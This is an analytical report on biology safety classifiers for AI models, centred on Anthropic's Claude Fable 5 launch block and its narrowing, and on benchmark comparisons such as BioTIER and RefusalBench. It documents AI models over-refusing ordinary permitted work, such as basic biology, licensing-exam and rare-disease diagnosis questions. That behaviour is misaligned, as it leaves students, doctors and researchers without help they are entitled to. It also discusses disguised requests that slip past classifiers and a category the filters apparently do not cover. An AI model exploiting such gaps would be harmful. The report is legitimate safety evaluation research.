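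Models also differ widely in how often they refuse these requests. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused all 631 of them, while 20 of the 32 models refused fewer than 5%. A low refusal rate could mean that a developer decided venom toxins are too unlikely to cause mass casualties to be worth restricting, or that it tried to restrict them and failed.

### Whether guarding a few steps is enough

Anthropic bases its case for a narrow scope on how weapons projects fail. The experts it consulted in 2025, including specialists at Deloitte and SecureBio, said that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often goes wrong and frequently involves at least one bottleneck. An attacker who can't get past a bottleneck gains nothing from help with the rest of the project. On this view, a developer can answer nearly all biology questions and still prevent most of the harm by blocking help with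 the bottlenecks.

Narrow rules may also be easier to defend. Anthropic argued that a classifier that bothers few people gives few people a reason to look for ways around it, and that legitimate users who are blocked can apply for an exemption. Wintermute and colleagues also point to barriers outside the model, such as laboratory oversight and the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

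An invented example shows how much this argument depends on there being few decisive steps. Suppose 100 harmful conversations are divided between two subjects, each of which also has 100,000 legitimate conversations. The first subject contains the known bottlenecks. The developer will accept wrongly blocking 5,000 legitimate conversations in total, and its classifier separates harmful from legitimate conversations equally well in both subjects, with a gap of 3, measured as in the earlier ROC example.

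| What the developer guards | Caught if 95 of 100 are in the first subject | Caught if 70 of 100 are in the first subject |
|---|---|---|
| First subject only | 87 | 64 |
| Both, with half the wrong blocks allowed in each | 85 | 85 |
| Both, with the best division of wrong blocks | 89 | 86 |

If nearly all the danger is in the first subject, guarding both subjects equally is slightly worse than guarding only the first, because it forces a higher threshold on the first subject, where most of the attackers are. If the danger is more spread out, guarding only the first subject lets through more than a third of the harmful conversations.

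Judging by the last row, a developer seldom has to leave a subject out altogether. With 95 harmful conversations in the first subject, the best division allows only about 390 wrong blocks in the second. That is enough to catch three of the five harmful conversations there, and it reduces the number caught in the first subject by less than one. In effect, the developer restricts the second subject but sets a very high threshold for it. This works only if the classifier can confidently recognise some harmful requests in that subject. If the gap there were 1 instead of 3, the best division would allow almost no wrong blocks in the second subject, and the developer would lose almost nothing by omitting it.

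The case for a narrow category weakens as models become more capable, because different people benefit from their help. Anthropic's 2025 argument was about amateurs, who need support throughout a project. A model at the CB-2 level could stand in for a rare specialist on an expert team that already knows how to do most of the work. Such a team might need help with only one difficult problem in virology or protein design, and it could describe that problem as a drug company would. Help with more areas of professional biology would then determine whether a project succeeds. The team would also need relatively few answers, and Anthropic said in 2025 that its protection was weaker against attackers who need little guidance.

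The change in Anthropic's rules supports this objection. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 but still restricted dual-use research on the public version. It evidently thought that the list of steps worth guarding had already grown, or that it could no longer tell which steps belonged on it.

It is hard to say how capable a model should be before the rules expand. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, points out that Opus 5 looks slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, and asks why Fable needs broader biology classifiers if Opus doesn't. Anthropic's answer is that Opus 5 is weaker at open-ended work, because it wastes effort checking itself and misjudges how much a task requires. Those weaknesses would matter a great deal to someone designing a new weapon from scratch, but less to an expert with one well-defined question, the kind of user the broader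 rules are supposed to stop.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic guards the right steps, because the company keeps its detailed threat models secret to avoid encouraging misuse. That is a sensible precaution, but researchers who think the rules are too broad and biosecurity experts who think they are too narrow are both arguing about a list they haven't seen. Developers could show the list to vetted outside experts and publish the experts' verdict without revealing the list. The experts could say whether each subject was left out because it would help little in building a weapon, or because guarding it would have blocked too many legitimate users.

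## A broad biology block and its narrowing: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology, and narrowed the block two months later. The company published some figures about the change, and outside researchers tested the first version. The case shows how many false positives a developer can remove while still restricting professional research, but not how much protection it gives up.

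### A deliberately broad launch

Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. It automatically passed certain requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In August, Anthropic explained why its biology block had started out so broad. It believed Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Building a classifier that separates dangerous biology from the rest takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and finishing that work before release would have delayed the model by "weeks or months" for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The company therefore released the model for other fields, accepted the false positives and refined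 the classifier afterwards.

In this explanation, the alternative to the broad block was a later launch. The false positives on elementary questions came from the launch date, not from the ambiguity of biology. A question about how cells produce energy looks nothing like weapons work, so a better classifier could have let it through from the first day.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all the safeguards, not just the biology classifier. Anthropic also conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users.

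### Complaints about school biology

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When access returned on 1 July, users complained on X that Fable 5 would not answer basic questions. NDTV Profit described screenshots of flagged questions about mitochondria, how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Some users said they might cancel their subscriptions.

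A notice in the conversation told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. The person who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with the notice, so a weaker model probably replied. The screenshots show that the classifier was blocking material far below research level. They can't show how common the blocks were, because people rarely post questions that a model answers normally.

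The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke by August and that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

### Eight sets of medical questions

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured the blocks before Anthropic narrowed them. They sent Fable 5 questions from eight medical benchmarks, half of them text and half with images, and scored its answers against fixed answer keys, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. For comparison, they ran the same questions on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

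| Benchmark | Material | Questions | Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | Specialist board exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA (images) | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
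| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. Fable 5's refusals had little to do with difficulty, at least on MedQA. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 did not answer correctly, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, but on only 79.7% of the whole set.

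Most of the refused questions were about basic science. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers preclinical subjects such as anatomy and physiology, accounted for 92.3% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused and 45.1% of those it answered. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. The pattern was similar for the image questions from MedXpertQA, where basic science made up 62.5% of the refusals.

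About 70% of the Step 1 questions got through, which is hard to reconcile with a block on "almost all biology queries". Either the launch classifier was narrower than Anthropic's description, or that description fits research questions better than exam questions.

RareBench produced by far the highest refusal rate. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and other clinical features and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues then reran the refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer described the model as a clinical support system. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them, or 90.7%.

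The team concluded that the type of disease best explains these refusals, but it seems to have mislabelled the evidence. The paper gives refusal rates of 99.7%, 85.4%, 85.0% and 48.8% for the four collections of cases in RareBench and attributes them to the original prompt. Multiplying each rate by the number of cases listed for that collection gives a total of 1,011 refusals out of 1,115, which exactly matches the rerun. Under the original prompt, Fable 5 refused all but seven cases in the whole benchmark, so it must have refused at least 92% of the collection reported at 48.8%.

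The breakdown therefore shows which cases got through after the rewording, but it can't explain why Fable 5 refused nearly everything at first. None of the other explanations the team tested could either. In the collection with the lowest rate, the cases that got through were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, while nearly all the severe inherited metabolic disorders in children stayed blocked. Diagnosing a child's metabolic disorder has no obvious connection to weapons, so few people would dispute that these refusals were false positives.

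Okonkwo and colleagues sent each question to each model only once under a given prompt, so they could not measure how consistent the refusals were. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third. This could happen if the cases scored close to a threshold, where small differences in wording would decide the outcome.

### Refusals where Anthropic had described fallback

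Okonkwo and colleagues expected Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked questions, as Anthropic had said it would, but all 1,945 refusals were labeled as coming from Fable 5. The team suggested that the biology classifier might be acting far outside its stated scope, or that the refusals might come from a safeguard Anthropic had not disclosed.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, offers a simpler explanation for the missing fallback. Fable 5 falls back automatically in Anthropic's own products, but developers who use it through the API, the interface that connects their software to the model, have to switch fallback on. If they don't, a request that the classifier blocks at the start returns a refusal that contains no text and carries Fable 5's name, which is what the team usually saw. The testing software published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security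 Institute, works the same way. Okonkwo and colleagues do not mention switching fallback on.

Of the 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 contained no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. According to the guide, both patterns are normal, because a classifier can block an answer before it starts or interrupt it partway through.

The team can't prove from its data that the biology classifier caused every refusal. The model's own refusals carry the same marker as classifier blocks. Anthropic adds a category label that identifies which classifier fired, but the paper doesn't list that label among the recorded data. Still, Anthropic later said it had blocked almost all biology on purpose, which makes the biology classifier a much more likely cause than an undisclosed safeguard.

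The effect of a block therefore depended on how people reached Fable 5. A student using Anthropic's app would usually get an answer from a weaker model, while a hospital whose software had no fallback would get no answer.

### Under 5% of sessions and 99% of questions

Okonkwo and colleagues note that their refusal rates are far higher than the figure of less than 5% that Anthropic gave at launch. Both can be right, because Anthropic measured the share of all sessions in which a safeguard fired, including sessions about software, law or holidays, while the researchers measured the share of medical questions refused.

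A low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher one for biology. If biology makes up 2% of traffic and accounts for all the blocks, an overall rate of 0.05% means the classifier blocks 2.5% of biology requests, and a rate of 0.38% means it blocks 19%. Even if it blocked every biology request, the overall rate would be only 2%.

The classifier could therefore block every biology session and still affect less than 5% of all sessions, provided that biology makes up less than 5% of them. If biology made up 10%, the classifier could block less than half of the biology sessions. Without knowing biology's share, readers can't work out from the launch figure how often Fable 5's classifier blocked biology sessions.

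Counts of sessions or blocks can also understate how much help users lose. Anthropic says that over the API, once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, the system can send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. The classifier never fires on those messages because Fable 5 never receives them. One wrong block can leave a researcher with the weaker model for the rest of a conversation but is counted only once.

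The outside figures also depend on which questions are counted. The 17.4% refusal rate on MedQA combines a rate of about 30% for Step 1 questions, which make up just over half the test, with a rate of about 3% for the rest. If Step 1 questions had made up only a tenth of the test, the same classifier would have refused less than 6% of it. Neither percentage would predict how often a particular doctor or student would be refused.

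In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Those rates don't establish how often the classifiers block harmless biology questions.

### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the block. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, with comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

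The company expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, what might explain a symptom or how something in a biology course works. It also said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. By then, blocked requests went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. At launch, the safety margin was so wide that it included questions that were almost certainly harmless. The update moved the classifier's boundary closer to dual-use research but kept a narrower margin.

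Even if every request inside the margin is benign, narrowing it could let some harmful requests through. A classifier sorts a disguised request by how it looks, so the disguise has to look more innocent to get past a wider margin. How many more harmful requests get through depends on how much better the retrained classifier is at recognising disguises.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update mostly helped patients, students and doctors, and changed little for a vaccine researcher with a question about growing a virus.

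An 85% cut also doesn't show how many ordinary questions the classifier still blocks, because that depends on how many it blocked at launch. If it blocked 95% of them then, it would now block 14%, and if it blocked 30%, as with the Step 1 questions, it would now block 4.5%. Okonkwo and colleagues tested only the earlier version, so we can't tell from their results which figure is closer to the current rate.

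### The same cut, announced twice

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This is the reduction made in August, not a further one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compares the current safeguards with those at Fable 5's launch and says that the current ones apply to both models.

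However, the company had changed the denominator of the 85% figure from all biology-related fallbacks in August to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. To illustrate the difference, suppose that the launch classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on professional research, and that the update left all 100 research blocks in place.

| What fell by 85% | Elementary fallbacks left | Research fallbacks left | Fall in elementary fallbacks | Fall in all fallbacks |
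|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology fallbacks | 50 | 100 | 94% | 85% |
| Elementary fallbacks only | 135 | 100 | 85% | 77% |

Both statements can be accurate if research made up a very small share of the original fallbacks, or if research blocks fell by a similar amount. In the second case, the update would have loosened the rules on research more than Anthropic's description suggests. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

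The blocks may have been costing Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. This is only one founder's account, and it covers cybersecurity blocks as well as biology ones.

Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 even though the underlying model was more capable and the company held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". If a more capable model gives better answers to the requests that a classifier misses, the expected harm from each miss rises. Keeping the same safeguards therefore assumes that the rise was small.

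The block also covers some of the model's most useful abilities. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside organisations tested designs for 12 targets in the laboratory, and nearly half of the designs worked. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%. A drug developer could get that help only through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which had just enrolled its first participants.

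### Other models and a charge for blocked requests

Researchers could avoid Fable's blocks by choosing an Opus model. Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5, so biology questions to Opus 5 did not trigger the fallback that they did on Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Switching to a newer Opus model became a less dependable way round the blocks with Opus 5.5, which refused the question about preparing patient samples that Opus 5 answered in the bede.im test. One refusal doesn't show how much biology Opus 5.5 restricts. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the models that can take over when Opus 5.5 blocks a request, the same two as for Fable 5.1.

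The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covered only the classifiers on Fable 5, but by late November it also described those on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model separately, so the models don't necessarily block the same biology. Developers using the API still had to switch fallback on, but they could now let Anthropic choose the replacement model.

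In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. By November, it charged for such requests in biology, though not in cybersecurity, saying that it wanted to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limited the charge to categories in which it had measured "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026".

At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. If an automated research agent sends 200,000 tokens of notes and data with each request, a block could cost up to $2, though much less if the system had already stored most of that text.

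Anthropic defines a false positive so narrowly that the classifier can block a virologist's legitimate question without that counting as a mistake. A low volume of false positives also doesn't imply a low rate. If few people ask Fable about biology, perhaps because they expect a block, the volume will be low even if the classifier blocks a large share of their questions.

Help Net Security reported a 40% fall in biology blocks for Fable 5.2 in November. Combined with the August cut, that would leave 9% of the launch blocks if both reductions applied to the same kinds of request. But the August figure mostly reflected elementary questions, so the combined figure probably overstates the progress on research.

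### The missing half of the comparison

Anthropic removed most of the blocks on elementary biology questions in less than two months, including almost three weeks when the model was offline. It kept its rules against virology, toxicology and molecular design throughout. A developer willing to work on its classifier for a few more weeks could therefore have restricted dangerous virology without blocking questions about mitochondria.

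The case offers much less evidence about how far a developer can reduce false positives among professional biologists. Their questions overlap with those of sophisticated attackers, and Anthropic continued to block both. It made progress on the requests that were easiest to distinguish from an attacker's.

It is also unclear whether the narrower classifier catches as much as the old one. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall for either version. Users would have seen the same 85% reduction even if recall had fallen substantially.

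An invented example shows how much recall could have changed. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 95% of ordinary biology questions and Anthropic achieved the whole reduction by raising the threshold, without improving the classifier. The gap has the same meaning as in the earlier ROC example.

| Gap | Recall at launch | Recall after an 85% cut in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 47% |
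| 2 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The developer gives up little protection if ordinary and restricted questions look very different. A question about a blood test probably looks very different from one about altering a virus, and retraining should have widened that gap. The gap would be smaller, and the loss of protection greater, for requests that attackers have disguised. A single recall figure could hide this, so disguised and undisguised requests would need separate figures.

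Even separate recall figures would leave out any hazardous request that fits the description of a newly permitted clinical or educational use, because it may count as allowed under the new rules.

One published detection rate for Fable 5 concerns a different system. Since June, Claude has assessed many of its own conversations after answering and flagged suspicious ones for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reported that on Fable 5, these assessments found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessments cover many kinds of harm and don't block anything. The 78% and 94% figures also measure agreement between two systems, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower them.

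In November, Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. For the August update, the company published only a change in the number of fallbacks. It could run the launch classifier and its replacement on the same private set of restricted and disguised requests and publish the share each caught, without revealing the requests.

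## What comparisons across models show about attainable coverage

A developer that reports only how often its safeguards block people leaves out how many harmful requests they catch. Outside researchers can measure both by sending many models the same two lists of questions, one that the models should refuse and one that they should answer. If any model does well on both, other developers could probably match it, and their false positives or coverage gaps would be hard to call unavoidable. Two teams published such comparisons in 2026 and reached very different verdicts on some of the same models. Both counted what a user would see, so a refusal in their results may come from the classifier or from the model.

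### BioTIER's two lists

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger comparison, done at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 questions, each of which had to pass three rounds of expert review. The team divided the questions into three sets according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
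| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

A public model should therefore refuse the 398 questions in the first two sets. The team asked 52 models from ten developers every question ten times between April and June 2026. A reply counted as a refusal if the provider's system reported a block. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. Partial answers and answers full of warnings still counted as answers, and the team did not check whether answers were correct.

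Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the 52 models. It refused 96.4% of the high-risk questions, which models should refuse, while the most permissive model refused 5.6%. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the high-risk questions and answered 78.7% of the harmless ones. The other heavily guarded Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%.

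### Whether catching more means answering less

Marshall and colleagues argue that more safety "need not come at the cost of decreased utility". Their best evidence is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested in May and again on 2 July. It refused 45.5% of high-risk questions in the first test and 73.5% in the second, while its score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had probably put a filter around the model between the tests, because nearly all the refusals in July came from the provider's system, whereas none had in May.

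A model can refuse most high-risk questions and still answer nearly all harmless ones. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning refused 77.3% of the high-risk questions and GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and both answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. But all eight models that refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones. No model refused between about 80% and 90% of the high-risk questions, so the results can't show where refusals of harmless questions begin to rise.

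An ROC curve can explain both findings. Suppose one classifier guarded all these models and the developers differed only in where they set its threshold. A gap of 2.8 between the average scores of harmful and harmless questions, measured as in the earlier examples, would then fit most of the results.

| Model | High-risk questions refused | Harmless questions refused, predicted | Harmless questions refused, measured |
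|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | 0.2% | about 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | 1.5% | about 4% or less |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 77.3% | 2.0% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 12.2% | 10.6–13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 15.8% | 23.7% |

On this curve, Gemini could have made its whole improvement by lowering a threshold, with only about two more wrong refusals among the 144 harmless questions, too few for the test to detect reliably. At higher refusal rates, the same step would add far more wrong refusals, and refusing 99% of the high-risk questions would mean refusing about 32% of the harmless ones. The real systems differ in many ways, and a handful of results can't establish the shape of a curve, but these results can be explained without assuming that any developer has escaped the trade-off.

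Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the curve predicts, so some of their over-refusal was probably avoidable. Results from the next Opus model, Opus 4.8, support this. It answered at least ten more of the harmless questions than Opus 4.7, while the number of high-risk questions wrongly answered in most runs rose only from 20 to 22.

All eight models that refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions come from Anthropic. The comparison therefore can't separate the harmless questions refused because of strictness in general from those refused because of Anthropic's way of achieving it. A model from another developer could settle this by refusing 95% of the high-risk questions and answering 98% of the harmless ones, but none of the 52 models did both.

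### What the harmless list contains

Marshall and colleagues chose many of the harmless questions because they lie close to the boundary. Ten of the set's 24 themes cover subjects such as epidemiology, biosafety rules and the history of weapons programmes, and these themes supply 60 of the 144 questions. The team concludes that the strictest models are too cautious about questions near the boundary, not about biology in general.

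The detailed results only partly support that conclusion. In most runs, Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 questions near the boundary (38%), but it also refused 10 of the other 84 (12%). For Opus 4.7, the figures were 35% and 8%. The refused questions away from the boundary included some on protein engineering and structural biology. The samples are small, so 10 refusals in 84 questions are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 21%.

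In a more ordinary mix, with only one biology question in 20 coming from near the boundary, a rough estimate from these figures is that Sonnet 4.6 would refuse about 13% of all biology questions and Opus 4.7 about 10%. These rates are about half of what their overall scores suggest, but still several times those of most other models.

The test also leaves out much of the burden on professionals. It counts a refusal as correct for all 149 questions in the dual-use set, even though the team wants verified scientists to get answers to them. A virologist without verified access would call many of those refusals false positives. Marshall and colleagues report that utility did not fall, but they measured it only on the 144 questions that anyone may ask.

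This might explain two other changes that the team found in July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the high-risk questions had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Neither model's score on harmless questions changed by more than about two points, since both had already answered nearly all of them and had little room to improve. Any benefit to researchers would have appeared in the dual-use set, where the scoring counts it as a loss.

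### A gap that a stricter threshold does not close

Nearly every model let through questions from one theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, a theme that Marshall and colleagues did not name. It has 12 questions, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Sonnet 4.6 answered six and Opus 4.8 answered ten.

Chance is a poor explanation for this. Outside the theme, Opus 4.8 wrongly answered only 12 of 386 high-risk questions, or about 3%. At that rate, it would be unlikely to answer even one question in a theme of 12. The classifiers probably did not cover this subject at all.

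Developers may have left the theme out on purpose, because they thought it would help little with a weapon or because too many legitimate users ask about it. They may also have overlooked it, or SecureBio's experts may be wrong to put it among the most dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can see neither the questions nor the developers' rules.

A model can refuse too much and too little at the same time. Sonnet 4.6 refused more than a third of the harmless questions near the boundary, but still answered half the questions on a theme that SecureBio thinks almost nobody should get help with. Lowering the threshold further would mostly make it refuse more questions that resemble the subjects its safeguards already cover. To close the gap, Anthropic would have to add the subject to its rules. The test includes no harmless questions matched to the theme, so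 it can't measure how many more harmless questions the model would then refuse.

Blocking more questions also has a limited effect for one developer while others block fewer. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 high-risk questions, and adding the answers of the other 51 models raised the total only to 388. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 together answered about 60% in July. Some of those answers may be wrong or useless, so the counts are an upper limit on the help an attacker could get.

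### Open-weight models and the effect of training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make users keep a classifier in front of the model, so the model's refusals come mainly from its training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 open-weight models, including Beam.

Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk questions, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, while the other ten refused at most 35.9%. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, and the rest answered between 97.7% and 100%. Muse Glimmer did about as well as the best closed models outside Anthropic. Training can apparently bring a model to the middle of the range while causing it to refuse few harmless questions, though users who run the model themselves may be able to undo that training.

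Beam refused dual-use research questions more often (67.3%) than the more dangerous questions in the Catastrophe Avoidance set (62.9%). A developer that wanted to reduce the burden on scientists without losing protection would aim for the opposite.

Scores from the two teams are not directly comparable. GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3% of the high-risk questions in Reflection AI's test and 47.1% in SecureBio's, a 14-point difference that is larger than many of the differences between models. Reflection AI ran each question three times instead of ten, used different models as judges, and scored empty replies differently.

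Reflection AI also reports how the two error rates changed during training, using its own test of harmful and harmless requests on many subjects. In the stage that rewarded safe behaviour, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The next stage combined several specialised models into one and reversed most of this: refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together increased refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and reduced answers to harmless requests by about 1.6%.

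Model size had a larger effect. In an early experiment, the company trained a model of 100 billion parameters and one of 501 billion on the same safety data. The larger one over-refused about half as often, but its score on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. Anthropic had also found that larger classifiers block fewer advanced science questions, so greater skill at assessing biology seems to help both in the model itself and in a separate classifier.

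### Changing only the protein

The high-risk and harmless questions in BioTIER differ in more than their danger. The harmless ones tend to be shorter and more conceptual, so a model could score well partly by refusing long, practical requests. Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to avoid this problem. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks and made three versions of each, which differ mainly in the protein involved:

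- **Benign:** a human protein that drug researchers study.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that laboratories must handle at biosafety level 3, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the strictest US controls or containment rules.

They sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. To measure how well a model told the versions apart, they used Youden's J, which subtracts the false-positive rate from recall:

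J = recall − false-positive rate

A model's J is 0 if it refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19 models. The last column of the table replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 others that openly ask for help causing harm and give no medical or defensive reason.

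| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J | J with openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
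| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model but hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts about human proteins but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to reconcile with a policy based on risk.

The Claude models' refusals depended heavily on the kind of task. Even with human proteins, they refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline organisms, they refused every design request but only 35% of requests to write analysis software. If Anthropic's rules restrict protein design as such, many of these refusals follow the rules, and the company would not count them as false positives.

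The paper gives two ranges for the refusal rates of the 19 models, 0.1% to 94.6% in the abstract and 0.6% to 94.9% in part of the text. The detailed results match the first. The second may come from a different definition of refusal, because the paper is inconsistent about whether off-topic and unfinished replies count. The definition makes little difference for most models, but DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement.

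### What a high J does and does not establish

The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench still have a legitimate research purpose. One task asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. In the dual-use version, the target is a bacterial toxin, and a protein that binds to it might become an antidote. A model that refuses every such prompt gets perfect recall in the calculation of J, but it could also stop useful work on treatments. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that no independent experts judged which refusals were warranted.

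The last column of the table avoids that problem, and it changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the openly harmful ones, so its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Grok 4.20 refused all the openly harmful prompts. Both models refused less than 4% of the benign ones, so high recall with few false positives seems attainable when people state a harmful aim. The result is tentative because there were only 15 openly harmful prompts, and competent attackers have no reason to state their aim.

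J also weights the two error rates equally, which developers have no particular reason to do. If the dual-use prompts count as harmful, Opus 4.6 catches 18.3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Grok 4.20 but wrongly refuses 30.3 points more of the benign ones. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, Opus does less expected harm when a miss is more than about 166,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A developer that fears a pandemic could reasonably prefer Opus despite its lower J.

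No such weighting makes the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 an improvement on this test. J fell by 65% because the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6% on benign prompts and stayed at 100% on dual-use prompts. Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts in most runs, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and it newly answered none. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so RefusalBench would not have shown any gain against harder requests.

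BioTIER leaves some room for such a gain, and the measured gain was small. Opus 4.7 answered 20 of the 398 high-risk questions it should have refused, four fewer than Opus 4.6, but it also refused at least ten more of the 144 harmless ones. Whether the improvement justifies the extra refusals depends on how dangerous those four questions were, which can't be determined from the published scores.

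### Different verdicts on the same models

Grok 4.20 refused less than 5% of the harmless questions in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, but results for some other models differed sharply between the two. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench but about 2% or less of those in BioTIER. Kimi K2.6 was the strictest model in RefusalBench, yet in BioTIER it answered nearly all the harmless questions and refused less than 30% of the high-risk ones.

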